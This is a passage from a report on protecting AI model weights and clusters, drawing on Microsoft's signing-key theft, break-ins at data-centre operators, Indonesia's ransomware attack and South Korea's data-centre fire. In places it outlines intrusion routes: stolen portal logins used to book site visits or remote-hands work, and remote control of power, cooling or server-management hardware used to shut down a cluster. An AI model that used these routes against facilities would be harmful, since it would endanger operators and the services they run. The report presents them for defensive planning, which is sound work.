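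Some of the emails contained passwords and other secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft. The group had also taken correspondence between Microsoft and US government agencies. CISA's emergency directive *ED 24-02* (2024) required affected agencies to reset any exposed credentials by 30 April.

If the same team set up the test tenant today, company policy would require multifactor authentication, according to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024). A policy for new tenants does not protect old ones that people have forgotten. To apply the policy everywhere, a company needs a complete list of what it owns, and deleting what it no longer uses shortens the list.

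### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in early November 2023, a few weeks before Midnight Blizzard got in, and made security the company's top priority in May 2024. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) describes the main repair, in which Microsoft moved the signing keys for its public and US government clouds into hardware security modules and set the keys to rotate automatically. A hardware security module holds a key and produces signatures on request without releasing it.

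Attackers can also target the software that requests the signatures. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had moved the consumer signing service to servers with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory. The table matches the main changes to the failures, with figures from the first report and later ones, including Microsoft's November 2025 list of progress by objective.

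| Failure | Change | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| The key left its protected system by an unknown route | Protected hardware for keys; confidential computing for the signing service; limits on access to crash dumps | Keys moved by September 2024; about 95 per cent of the business system's signing machines moved by November 2025 |
| A seven-year-old key still worked | Automatic rotation without human involvement | Complete for the main sign-in systems by September 2024 |
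| Email accepted a token from the wrong sign-in system | Standard software for checking tokens | 73 per cent of business tokens for Microsoft's own applications in September 2024; over 94 per cent in November 2025 |
| A forgotten test tenant led to corporate email | Removal of unused tenants and applications | 6.3 million tenants gone by April 2025, and 560,000 more by November |
| Microsoft lacked old logs, and customers had to pay for detailed ones | Two-year retention inside Microsoft; more logs for all customers, with 180 days free instead of 90 | Two-year retention in place for the sign-in systems by September 2024, with other services following |

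Microsoft also tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security and added security to every employee's performance review. Any contact with the signing-key systems now alerts on-call staff. Of the technical changes, those to the keys address the 2023 failure most directly. If someone stole a key again, rotation would limit how long it worked.

### Activity and results

Many of the numbers in the progress reports measure effort, including course completions and new detection rules. Microsoft said that the equivalent of 34,000 engineers were working full-time on the initiative, and the November edition of Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) raised this to 35,000. The deletion of millions of tenants seems more substantial, but Midnight Blizzard needed only one, and customers cannot tell from the total whether any dangerous ones are left.

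Other figures are more useful because they measure how widely a defence applies. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, reports that phishing-resistant multifactor authentication covers 99.97 per cent of user and device combinations, up from 92 per cent of employees' everyday work accounts in April 2025. This type of sign-in defeats password spraying and fake sign-in pages. The remaining 0.03 per cent would still leave 300 openings for attackers to look for in every million combinations.

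Few of the figures measure results. The one that comes closest is the share of cloud vulnerabilities that Microsoft dealt with within its shortened deadline, which was 73 per cent in April 2025 and 72 per cent in November. Microsoft was adding products and less serious flaws to the programme, so the flat rate may hide some improvement. The published summaries do not give the number of successful intrusions or how long Microsoft took to notice them. Microsoft's red team, employees who attack the company to test its defences, prompted further protection for the signing keys, but customers would learn more from knowing how often the team's attacks still succeed.

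Completion has also been slow. In April 2025, five of the initiative's 28 objectives were nearly complete. By July 2026, three had reached their target and another three were close, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

Outside opinion of the initiative is mixed. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, credits Microsoft with a significant effort to replace old technology and improve basic security. Practical 365's *Practical Protection* says it is hard to tell from outside whether the initiative is working. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects Microsoft's claim to the largest such effort in history, because the company did not halt development of its main products as it had for a security campaign in 2002. The Board had asked Microsoft to consider putting security work ahead of new features, and Microsoft marked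 that recommendation complete in September 2024.

Two incidents in 2025 showed that problems with keys and tokens remained. In one, the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that an old Microsoft interface did not check which organisation certain internal tokens came from. This was again a missing check on a token's origin, in a part of the sign-in system that the initiative had not yet cleaned up. An attacker could have used the tokens to act as an administrator for almost any business customer. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of his report in July and found no sign that anyone had abused it.

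In the same month, attackers, including Chinese state groups, broke into SharePoint document servers that customers ran themselves. They stole cryptographic keys that let them return after a customer installed Microsoft's fix, unless the customer also replaced the keys. These servers were outside Microsoft's data centres, so the attack is weaker evidence about the initiative.

The next threat to signing keys may be a mathematical weakness serious enough to let an attacker work out the private key from the public one, even if the private key never left its hardware module. In July 2026 Microsoft was aiming to move its critical products to post-quantum cryptography by 2029, which now looks late compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's target of 2027.

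### Keys and model weights

A signing key and the weights of a leading model are both small files relative to what a thief can gain from them, and the owner of either may not notice that someone has copied it. But a few terabytes of weights are roughly a billion times larger than a key of a few kilobytes, so it is much easier to detect someone transferring them out of a data centre.

The Board recommended keeping logs of access to a key for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. A developer could do the same for every copy of its weights. Crash dumps also need attention, even though Microsoft never proved its theory about them. A memory snapshot taken when a chip running a model fails may contain part of the weights, so engineers should not be able to send it to an ordinary debugging system or an outside supplier without a check.

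A stolen key and stolen model weights differ most in how far the owner can recover from the theft. Microsoft could revoke the stolen key because a key is useful only while other computers accept it. Stolen weights work without any such acceptance, and replacing the model with a new version does not disable the stolen copy. That copy loses some of its value as better models appear, but it keeps every ability it had on the day of the theft. For weights, a company's money is therefore better spent on preventing theft than on recovering from it.

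Prevention is also harder for model weights than for signing keys. Signing a token is a small calculation, so a key can stay inside a hardware security module, a device that does nothing else. No such module can run a leading model, which takes many chips, each holding its share of the weights in memory in a form it can compute with. The Board recognised that these modules may not be practical at some scales even for keys, but still recommended isolating the secret and releasing as little of it as possible. For a model, this means treating the whole cluster as the protected device, with requests going in and only answers coming out.

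Even a perfect version of that arrangement would protect a model less well than it would protect a key. A model's answers reveal some of what it has learned, which makes distillation possible, whereas a properly made signature reveals practically nothing about the key used to make it.

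## GDS, ST Telemedia and CyrusOne: theft of operators' own records

Data centre operators keep records of who holds the physical keys, along with floor plans, wiring diagrams and lists of the people allowed in. They often store these records on ordinary office systems, beside sales contacts and support requests. Thieves took customers' login details from two large Asian operators, GDS and ST Telemedia, in or before 2021. In August 2026, an extortion group claimed to have taken floor plans and key inventories from the American operator CyrusOne. There is no public evidence that anyone used records from either incident to enter a building, but an intruder would find them useful.

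### How a customer's account can open a door

A colocation customer has to get its own staff, and any engineers it hires, into someone else's building. It normally does this through the operator's customer portal, a website where it can also report faults and order services. Procedures vary, but a visit usually goes like this:

1. An employee whom the customer has authorised signs in to the portal and enters the visitor's name and the time of the visit.
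2. The operator adds the visitor to the list at the guard's desk.
3. The guard compares the visitor's identity document with the list and hands over a badge for the right hall.

The guard checks that the visitor is the person named in the request, but not that the customer made it. If a thief submitted the request with a stolen password, a guard who follows the procedure will still let the wrong person in. Microsoft's email service had a similar gap when it accepted tokens from the wrong sign-in system.

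The portals in the Asian case handled more than visits. *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations*, a report by the Californian security company Resecurity, lists functions for access permission, "material movement" (equipment entering or leaving the building) and "remote hands". With remote hands, the operator's technicians work on a customer's servers on request, for example to restart a machine or replace a part. Someone who could order that work in a customer's name might not need to visit.

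### The logins from GDS and ST Telemedia

Resecurity sent its first warnings in September 2021. Its report does not name the two operators, but Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Scored Corporate Giants’ Logins for Data Centers* (2023) identified them as GDS Holdings of Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC) of Singapore. About 2,000 of their customers were affected. These included Amazon, Apple, Alibaba, Goldman Sachs and Walmart, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Customer data stolen from GDS and STT GDC*.

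The intruders probably got into the Chinese operator through a vulnerable helpdesk or ticketing program that connected to other systems. Resecurity estimated, with moderate confidence, that they collected over 2,000 records. These seemed to contain passwords, email addresses, mobile numbers and references to identity cards, which the operator probably used to verify customers. The intruders also took over an internal email account that staff used to register visitors, and obtained a list of about 30,000 security cameras, many with passwords such as "admin". They took a database of about 1,210 customer records from the Singaporean operator, presumably by a similar route.

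The hackers then tried the logins. In the customer accounts, they looked for who managed each customer's operations, which services it bought, what equipment it had installed and whether it could order remote hands. Resecurity found signs of attempts on the portal accounts of ten organisations. Data Center Dynamics, citing Bloomberg, reported that the hackers got into at least five accounts, including that of China's main platform for trading foreign exchange and debt.

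Some of the passwords worked for a long time. GDS forced its customers to change their passwords around 24 January 2023, sixteen months after the first warnings and after Resecurity had contacted China's national cyber response team. ST Telemedia did the same at about that time. *Resecurity warns about cyber-attacks on data center service providers* (Paganini, 2023) reports that the thief offered the data for sale on a criminal forum on 28 January, and that a large part of it appeared on another forum on 20 February.

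Resecurity thinks the forced reset probably prompted the sale, because the thief could see the passwords losing their value. It also considered that state hackers might have staged the sale to pass as ordinary criminals. It did not link the theft to any known group.

### The dispute over how much it mattered

Both operators played down the theft. GDS said its portal handled "non-critical service functions" such as support requests, equipment deliveries and maintenance reports, and that requests typically needed offline confirmation. STT GDC said the stolen logins were a partial, outdated list for a ticketing tool with no connection to its other systems. The company said it had noticed no data loss or effect on its customer portals (Dissent, 2023, *Singapore data centre says no data loss discovered*).

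The portals probably gave no direct network route to customers' servers, as the operators said. Several customers gave similar accounts. Tencent said that it manages its own servers and that the operators' staff cannot read the data on them. BMW said the impact was very limited, though it also urged GDS to improve its security.

An equipment delivery is a way into the building, even if GDS counts it as non-critical. The offline confirmation GDS described was therefore the most important control, and its strength depends on how staff carried it out. A phone call would expose a false request if staff used a number the operator held separately, but not if they used one given in the request. An impostor who knows an employee's mobile number and identity card details can sound convincing. GDS's word "typically" also leaves open how often staff skipped the call.

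GDS and Resecurity also disagree about the delay. GDS blamed one customer for not changing a former employee's password and called this an isolated event. Resecurity contacted some of the affected organisations, and a number of them confirmed that their staff had used the logins. Some had never heard of any incident. Resecurity had a reason to stress the danger because it sells security services, including to some of the victims, while the operators had a reason to minimise it. Even on GDS's account, an operator can avoid relying on each customer to change former employees' passwords by resetting every password at once.

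The reset fixed the most urgent problem by disabling the stolen passwords, but it came late. The thieves still had the phone numbers, the identity card references and the names of the people who approve visits. Requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in would have made the passwords much less useful from the day of the theft.

### The claim against CyrusOne

CyrusOne, based in Dallas, runs more than 60 data centres in the United States, Europe and Japan and offers them for uses including AI work. Its reported customers include Microsoft and Meta. On 20 August 2026 ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it, listed an unnamed victim on its website. On 23 August it named CyrusOne, complained that the company was refusing to pay $13 million and gave it until the end of 24 August to get in touch.

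The group's post, preserved in ransomware.live's *CyrusOne, LLC* (2026), claims 12.9 million records from Salesforce, the company's sales and customer database, and 288,729 files from SharePoint, its document store. The files supposedly included:

- floor plans, electrical diagrams and drawings of the security systems
- inventories of physical keys, with verification photographs
- audits of contractors' badges and reports of active badges
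- thousands of signed contracts and leases
- the procedures for keeping power and cooling running
- access-control forms and a spreadsheet of passwords.

Such records would be more useful together than separately, because a floor plan shows where a cage is, a lease shows who rents it, and a badge report shows who enters it. Researchers at the news site Cybernews described the contracts as "a customer list overlaid on a building map", according to TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider*. When that article appeared on 26 August, two days after the deadline, the group had released no samples and CyrusOne had not commented.

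ShinyHunters later published data. On 7 October, Have I Been Pwned, which lets people check whether their email address has leaked, added the breach to its list. Its entry, *CyrusOne Data Breach*, reports about 373,500 different email addresses belonging to users, sales leads and employees. Most of the data was business contact information, such as names, job titles and phone numbers, but it also included support tickets and other information about the company's operations.

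That is one address for roughly every 35 Salesforce records the group had claimed, but the group did not necessarily lie. Folgner (2026) explains in *Who is ShinyHunters* that the first figure in a breach report usually counts database rows rather than people. One customer can account for many rows, and some rows may be duplicates or test data. In data stolen from the clothing company Carhartt, removing duplicates and test data cut the number of email addresses from 24.9 million to 12.9 million.

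A count of email addresses also doesn't show whether the group had the drawings. Have I Been Pwned warns people about their personal data, and a floor plan contains little of that. Its phrase about the company's operations could cover an electrical diagram or a delivery schedule. The evidence that the group stole contacts and support tickets is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it stole floor plans, badge audits and key inventories is mainly the word of criminals who wanted $13 million. The tickets alone could help an intruder if they mention who visits, what equipment is failing and where it is.

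The same group had made a similar claim in June against American Tower, which owns mobile phone masts. It claimed to have GPS positions and unencrypted gate codes for compounds across the United States, according to DeXpose's *ShinyHunters Breach American Tower Corporation* (2026). The data it later published contained more than 200,000 email addresses, along with names, postal addresses and phone numbers, but Have I Been Pwned's *American Tower Data Breach* does not mention gate codes. An owner whose gate codes may have been stolen should still change them, because doing so costs little compared with a break-in.

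### What CyrusOne's customers have heard

As of early December 2026, neither CyrusOne nor any of its large customers appeared to have commented publicly on the theft, though CyrusOne may have told the customers privately. Without a statement from the company, outsiders cannot know how the group got in, which sites the documents covered or whether CyrusOne has changed any locks.

CyrusOne had been more open about an earlier attack. On 4 December 2019 ransomware encrypted files belonging to six customers whose computers the company managed, most of them at its New York data centre. CyrusOne confirmed the incident, refused to pay and began restoring the systems, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Ransomware attack hits CyrusOne data center and customers*. The attack did not affect colocation customers. The malware was probably a version of REvil, according to SiliconANGLE's *Data center provider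 CyrusOne hit by ransomware attack* (2019). CyrusOne (2019) said it had about 1,000 customers, so the attack affected fewer than 1% of them.

CyrusOne could repair the loss of service from the 2019 attack by restoring its systems, but it could not restore the confidentiality of the records stolen in 2026. Paying the thieves would have obtained only their promise to delete the records.

The law may not require much disclosure either. Digital Realty, another large operator, reported a 2025 breach to the state of Maine because it exposed the personal data of 1,364 people, one of whom lived in Maine. According to the notice, published in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*, the breach happened on 8 January and the company discovered it on 29 April. Digital Realty wrote to the people affected on 16 May and offered them two years of monitoring. A drawing of a customer's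 cage contains no personal data, so its theft would not require such a notice.

### The cost of each remedy

Remedies take much longer when the exposed item is more physical. In the table, the times for passwords, locks and access zones come from the Cybernews researchers, as reported in *Data Center Operator CyrusOne Hit by $13 Million Extortion Demand*. The other times are rough estimates.

| Exposed record | Remedy | Time | What the thief still knows |
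|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Reset them and require a second proof of identity | Hours | Who holds an account |
| Badge reports and audits | Cancel the badges, check each holder and issue new ones | Days or weeks | Who works there and for whom |
| Key inventories | Change the locks and hand out new keys | Months across many sites | Which doors have locks |
| Floor plans and security drawings | Redesign access zones; move doors and cameras | Months, with building work | The walls, shafts and plant rooms |
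| Location, structure and utility connections | Move to another building | Years | Nothing useful about the new site |

An operator can cancel a badge from a computer, because the lock checks a database each time someone presents one. To cancel metal keys, the operator has to change the lock on every door and give new keys to everyone who needs them, perhaps including the fire brigade. It should also store the new key inventory more securely than the old one.

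Redesigning a floor is harder still because the building is in use. Customers expect their computers to run 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows just over five minutes of interruption a year. Bloomberg Government's *KKR, GIP Data Center Ambitions Face Setback in CyrusOne Outage* (2025) reports that a CyrusOne building near Chicago that handles trillions of dollars of trading a day went down for ten hours in November 2025. That is more downtime than the 99.999 per cent standard allows in a century. An operator with such customers will be reluctant to disconnect a power room to move it.

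Some facts about a data centre stay the same for as long as the building stands, such as where the grid connection enters. The heavy transformers and cooling machines stand where the floor can bear them, and the builders laid the cables and pipes to suit. As the Cybernews researchers put it, "You can't patch a building." An electrical diagram that is accurate today will probably be mostly accurate in ten years, and it could help someone plan an attack on the power or cooling.

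Many of these facts were never secret. Planning files and satellite photographs show a good deal, and hundreds of builders and contractors have seen the inside. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows how their system works, so they make its security depend on a key they can replace. An operator can likewise rely on things it can change cheaply, such as badges, codes, guards' routines and the rules for confirming a visit. After a theft, it can also add an alarm or a second locked door where the stolen plans reveal a weak point, which costs less than moving the room.

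### What AI developers that rent space can do

An AI developer that rents an entire large site cannot keep its tenancy secret, as Epoch AI's public list shows. But the list does not show which hall holds the model checkpoints, where the cameras point or which employees can approve a visitor. The smaller sites that run finished models attract less attention, so the tenant's name is worth protecting there, because a thief could use it to pick out the right building from many similar ones.

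Operators tend to store this information together for convenience. Equinix, one of the largest operators, told customers of an Irish operator it had acquired that it was moving their business contact details to its own systems for purposes including support and invoicing (*Privacy Notice*, 2026). The details cover people who place orders and people who enter the data centres. This is ordinary practice, but a thief who breaks into such a system for a mailing list may also get the names of people with access to the buildings.

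Before signing the lease, a developer can ask the operator to separate these records. The operator can list the tenant under a code name in the sales database and keep the real name in a file that only a few finance and legal staff can open. It can store drawings of the developer's halls separately and let each contractor see only the room he is working on, and only until the job is done. The operator cannot delete the drawings, because electricians and firefighters need them. Code names cause some mistakes and delay, particularly in an emergency, so on-duty site staff need a reliable way to look them up.

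Visitor approval needs the most protection, because stolen login details could be used there to get someone into the building. It should run on a separate system from support tickets, and each approver should sign in with a hardware key. A second employee of the developer should confirm any request to visit machines that hold weights, or to have remote hands work done on them, by a route that does not depend on the portal. An approver's account should close automatically when they leave the company, which would have dealt with the forgotten password that GDS described.

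The developer should also receive its own record of every visit, delivery and job, and compare it with what its staff ordered. The State Department caught the intruders in its email in a similar way. Encrypted drives add protection if someone gets in, but they do not protect the weights of a running model or stop an intruder in the hall from pulling out a cable.

Finally, the contract should require the operator to promptly report any theft of site records, even if the records contain no personal data, and should state who pays to replace the locks.

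## Indonesia and South Korea: national data centres without usable backups

GDS and CyrusOne still had their records after thieves copied them, but the governments of Indonesia and South Korea lost the use of their data. Indonesia lost it to ransomware in June 2024, and South Korea to a battery fire in September 2025. In both countries, the damage depended on whether a usable copy existed somewhere the attacker or the fire could not reach, and much of the data had no such copy.

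### Ransomware in Surabaya

While Indonesia was building permanent national data centres, many of its agencies kept their systems in temporary ones. On 20 June 2024 attackers hit the temporary centre in Surabaya with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can sell the key. The program was Brain Cipher, a new variant of LockBit 3.0, according to The Jakarta Post (2024). Immigration systems failed and long lines formed at airports. The government refused to pay the $8 million the attackers demanded.

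Counts of the victims vary, probably because they measure different things. Reuters, in the South China Morning Post, reported that more than 230 public agencies were affected, while The Jakarta Post reported at least 282 agency databases. A later Straits Times report, quoted by Dissent (2024) in *Indonesia says it has begun recovering data after major ransomware attack*, put the number at more than 160 agencies.

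Ninety-eight per cent of the affected data had no backup. Agencies had been free to decide whether to back up their data, according to TechRadar's *Indonesia president orders audit of government data centers*, and evidently few had done so.

Immigration services recovered early because officials moved their data to Amazon's cloud, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, so officials must still have had a usable copy. Analysts expected agencies to have to collect most of the other data again.

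On 3 July the attackers apologised and released the decryption key free of charge, according to Fulcrum's *Indonesia’s National Data Centre Ransomware Attack*. Without the key, the affected agencies might have lost years of records. Ten days later the government was beginning to recover data. By 9 August about 90 per cent of the disrupted services were running again, though some data problems remained (Shafira, 2024, *Temporary National Data Center recovers 90 pct of services after June cyberattack*).

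### What became of Indonesia's orders

President Joko Widodo ordered an audit of the government's data centres on 28 June. The head of the state audit agency told ANTARA, the national news agency, that nobody had ever audited the national data centre's governance or finances. He did not say when the audit would finish. The president also told ministries to back up national data, according to Tempo's *Jokowi Orders Backup of National Data in Wake of PDN Hacking Case* (2024), and the communications minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, said that backup would become compulsory. Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, the director general in charge of the ministry's computing, resigned on 4 July. Budi Arie stayed in office despite a petition for his removal.

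It is hard to tell how much of this happened. Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat had announced on 1 July that services would run normally that month, with layered backups, but a tenth of the services were still down in August. Neither the audit's findings nor any later figure to compare with the 98 per cent appears to be public. In 2025 investigators began looking into possible corruption in the temporary centres. By then, only one of the four permanent centres the government had planned, in Bekasi, near Jakarta, had made any progress, according to Asia News Network's *Indonesian communications ministry faces graft probe over temporary data centres*.

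### The battery fire in Daejeon

South Korea's National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs data centres for government agencies. When its Daejeon centre opened in 2005, the batteries that keep servers running through a power cut were in a separate basement room. After 2012 NIRS put batteries in the server rooms, and in 2014 it began buying lithium-ion ones, which are hard to extinguish. This history comes from *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan drawn up by the country's National AI Strategy Committee after the fire.

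A 2022 fire at a private data centre in Pangyo alerted NIRS to the danger, and in 2024 NIRS started moving the batteries back to the basement. The Daejeon fire broke out during that work.

The state's Board of Audit and Inspection found that one of the two contractors NIRS had hired handed its whole share of the work to the other, which subcontracted its own share to a third company. That company brought in two firms that were not registered for electrical work (Financial News' *BAI*, 2026). NIRS knew that outside workers were coming but did not check their registration.

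On the evening of 26 September 2025, the workers were dismantling eight battery racks but had switched off only one and had not properly insulated the cable ends, according to *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* (Kim, 2026). The auditors presume that sparks between two of the racks started the fire.

The NIRS manual required staff to cut the power to the room and cover the equipment with waterproof sheets. Staff did neither before the firefighters arrived, then asked the firefighters not to use water because it might damage the network. Firefighters began spraying about three hours after the fire started and needed nearly 22 hours to put it out completely. The fire destroyed 384 batteries, according to The Korea Times (2025). NIRS had refused a fire inspection some time earlier because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms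 blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), but the unregistered electricians were still able to enter.

### Ninety-five days

Only one server room burned out, but by the next morning staff had shut down every system in the building. The final count was 709 systems, up from an initial 647, and included the government's main online portal, post office services and mobile identity cards.

Cooling returned to the undamaged floors within two days, but engineers spent about three weeks cleaning dust from equipment near the fire. By 14 November they had 693 systems running again in Daejeon. They moved the other 16 to a centre in Daegu and finished on 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

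NIRS had no recovery times ranked by each system's importance, so it started with the most damaged rooms. Of the 58 systems it should have restored first, 12 took more than three weeks.

Few systems could have run from another site. The auditors found that 54 of the 709 had disaster recovery arrangements, of which NIRS used seven. None of the 96 systems in the burnt room had a standby server, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. In March 2024, one agency had asked for a second site for a top-priority system. NIRS refused a month later because it had not yet settled its policy.

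Most of the data survived in backups, though 237 systems had kept the original and the backup in the same room. The main loss was from G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' working files. About 191,000 people at 74 agencies lost the files they had saved there, a total of 858 terabytes according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*.

NIRS had left G-Drive out of its backups because the files were so large and varied, and officials said its high-capacity, low-performance storage made an outside backup impossible. The volume alone did not prevent a backup, since 858 terabytes would take about eight days to copy at ten gigabits per second, and later backups would need to copy only the changes. Slow storage would lengthen the first copy, but NIRS could have bought faster equipment or backed up the most important folders.

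The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million, including lost working time and inconvenience to the public. NIRS had estimated 59.7 billion won.

### South Korea's repairs

The committee's plan led to a new ranking of more than 15,000 government systems by how much their failure would hurt the public. The recovery times in the table come from Han (2026), *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다*.

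| Grade | Example | Time to recover | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Resident register | Within 1 hour | Two sites run the system at the same time |
| A2 | Welfare portal | 3 to 12 hours | A second site stands ready to take over |
| A3 | Budget accounts | 1 to 5 days | A second site receives the data continuously; staff then start up servers |
| A4 | An agency's home page | Within 3 weeks | Backups in another place |

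The battery work is the furthest along. NIRS finished separating the batteries in Daejeon in January 2026, and since February a stricter standard has required fire walls between lithium batteries and computers at all public sites. A survey of 1,459 sites found that 56 did not comply. In May the interior ministry recommended that those sites comply, and it is tracking whether they do.

Work on the second sites is behind schedule. In February the plan was to build disaster recovery for 134 Daejeon systems during 2026. By October work on the 13 most important was only about to begin, with completion due in the first half of 2027. The other 121 should have live copies of their data in Gongju by the same date, but some may not have backup servers until 2028. Design work has also begun on 97 high-grade systems, and 이데일리's *‘행정망 마비’ 되풀이 막을까…윤호중, 화재 1년 국정자원 점검* (2026) also gives 2028 for the last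 of those. Another fire before then could still stop most of these services for weeks, although it should destroy less data.

A lack of money is probably not the main cause of the delay. The National Assembly approved 343.4 billion won for 2026 to improve disaster recovery and start moving out of Daejeon, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. That is almost as much as the fire cost. The government plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030 but has not decided what will replace it.

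Agencies with a second site must now also practise switching to it at least once a year. The committee modelled this rule on Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state company that cuts the power to its headquarters without warning to test whether its second site takes over.

### A copy, a backup and a second site

People often call all of these arrangements backup, but they protect against different things.

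A live copy, or replica, repeats every change to the original within seconds or minutes. If the replica is in another building, it survives a fire that destroys the original, and almost no data is lost. But it also repeats harmful changes, so when ransomware encrypts the original, the replica may soon hold the same encrypted files.

A backup is a copy of data saved at a particular time. It protects against ransomware only if the intruder cannot change or delete it, and intruders often look for backups first so that the victim has to pay. An operator can disconnect the backup from the network, for example by writing it to tape and removing the tape, or use storage that prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting a file before a set date. The operator still loses any data added since the last backup, which can be up to a day's work if backups are nightly.

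A second site has computers as well as data, so it can take over the service. Keeping more of it running shortens the interruption but costs more. The Korean plan doesn't count backups as disaster recovery, but it requires them even for systems with a second site. This is sensible because an intruder with an administrator's password might be able to encrypt both sites.

| Protection | Ransomware in Surabaya | Fire in Daejeon |
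|---|---|---|
| Copy in the same room | Little help | No help |
| Live copy in another city | Little help if the encryption spread to it | Would have saved G-Drive, but not kept services running |
| Unalterable backup in another city | Would have saved nearly all the data without the attackers' key | Would have saved nearly all of G-Drive, but not kept services running |
| Second site that can take over | Would have helped only if the intruders could not reach it | Would have cut weeks of interruption to hours |

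Indonesia therefore most needed unalterable backups. South Korea needed second sites for its important services and, for G-Drive, any copy in another building.

### What an interruption costs a training run

Checkpoints are an AI developer's backups. Developers use them mostly to recover from ordinary faults, by returning the cluster to the last checkpoint and repeating the work done since.

A training run on 100,000 chips that saves a checkpoint every hour would lose an average of 30 minutes of training to each fault, because a fault is equally likely at any point in the hour. If restarting takes another 15 minutes, each interruption loses an average of 45 minutes, or 75,000 chip-hours.

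Saving more often reduces this loss, but each save also takes time. If each save stops the run for 30 seconds and a fault occurs every ten hours on average, the total time lost per ten hours of training is as follows.

| Interval between checkpoints | Time spent saving | Work repeated | Restart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 min | 5 min | 15 min | 50 min |
| 25 minutes | 12 min | 12.5 min | 15 min | 39.5 min |
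| 1 hour | 5 min | 30 min | 15 min | 50 min |
| 4 hours | about 1 min | 120 min | 15 min | about 136 min |

The total is lowest when saving and repeated work take the same amount of time. The interval that achieves this is roughly the square root of twice the save time multiplied by the average time between faults. Here it is √(2 × 0.5 × 600), or about 24.5 minutes.

None of these intervals helps if the checkpoints burn with the cluster, as the backups of some Korean systems did. A fire on the sixtieth day would then destroy the whole run, or 144 million chip-hours. If the developer sent one checkpoint a day to another site, the fire would destroy only half a day of training on average, or 1.2 million chip-hours. The developer would still have to wait for another cluster, possibly for a long time, and an attack on several sites at once could remove the few alternative clusters.

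Sending a checkpoint every day is practical. A checkpoint contains the model's weights and the training program's running averages, which make it several times larger than the weights alone. A reasonable estimate for a trillion-parameter model is 14 terabytes, which takes a little over three hours to send at ten gigabits per second. Sixty such checkpoints would take up about as much space as G-Drive did, so developers delete most old ones. They should keep a few from different weeks in storage that can't be altered, in case an intruder has tampered with the recent ones.

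### More copies, more to steal

Keeping five copies of a civil servant's spreadsheet would have made it less likely to be lost. Extra copies of model weights also protect against loss, but they increase the risk of theft, so the developer has to weigh the two risks.

To illustrate the conflict, suppose that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed and a 1 per cent chance of being stolen each year, independently of the other copies.

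| Copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0% |
| 10 | negligible | 9.6% |

A second copy removes nearly all the risk of destruction. Each later copy protects against very little more, but adds about as much risk of theft as the second did. In practice, the copies also share risks, because one administrator's password may open all of them. Keeping the second copy in a distant place under different administrators is therefore more useful than adding a fourth or fifth.

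Encryption eases the conflict further. Before a checkpoint leaves the cluster, the developer encrypts it with a new key. It sends the encrypted file to the backup site and the key to a hardware security module that a different team runs elsewhere. The backup site's staff can store the file, move it and check that it is intact, but cannot read it. To steal the weights from the backup, someone would have to break into both places. The developer can also split the key among five people, for example, so that any three of them, but no fewer, can restore it.

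Separate keys also solve a problem with unalterable storage, where even the owner can't delete an old checkpoint early. If the developer destroys every copy of the key, the checkpoint becomes unreadable wherever it is stored. A thief who had already taken the encrypted file could still keep it in case someone broke the encryption later.

If the developer loses the key, it will have all its data but no way to read it, like the Indonesian agencies before 3 July. Keys need backups too, but they are so small that the developer can keep the parts in several safes and test every few months that they still open a checkpoint.

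Storing the key separately also slows recovery in an emergency. A site that must take over within an hour, like those for South Korea's A1 systems, needs the key close at hand, where an intruder may also find it. A training run can usually wait several hours while three people retrieve their parts of the key, but a service used by the public cannot. Such a service normally runs at several sites already, so losing one rarely threatens the last copy of the weights.

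## Power, cooling and server-management equipment

The Daejeon fire started among the servers' backup batteries. An intruder could also disrupt a data centre's computers through its power and cooling equipment, because staff can now monitor and adjust much of this equipment remotely over a network. Such an attack could stop an AI cluster without altering the software on its chips. Researchers have found many flaws that would make one possible, but confirmed cases inside data centres are rare.

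### How the equipment can stop a cluster

Electricity from the grid usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over during a power cut until the generators start. It then reaches a power distribution unit (PDU), which feeds the servers in a rack like a large power strip. Someone who controlled either device remotely could switch off everything it powers. An electrical diagram of the kind ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen from CyrusOne would show which device feeds which hall.

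Chillers, pumps and fans remove heat from the servers. A building management system adjusts this equipment and shows staff the sensor readings, so an intruder in that system might be able to reduce the cooling while the screens still show normal temperatures. Servers slow down and then switch off when they get too hot, so the usual result would be an outage rather than ruined chips.

Attackers can target a server more directly through the management controller inside it. *A Historic First*, an article by the firmware security company Eclypsium, warns that an attacker could use this controller to restart the server endlessly or permanently damage it with excessive voltage. The attacker might also spread from one controller to thousands of others on the same network, and staff would then have to go to the machines to stop the restarts.

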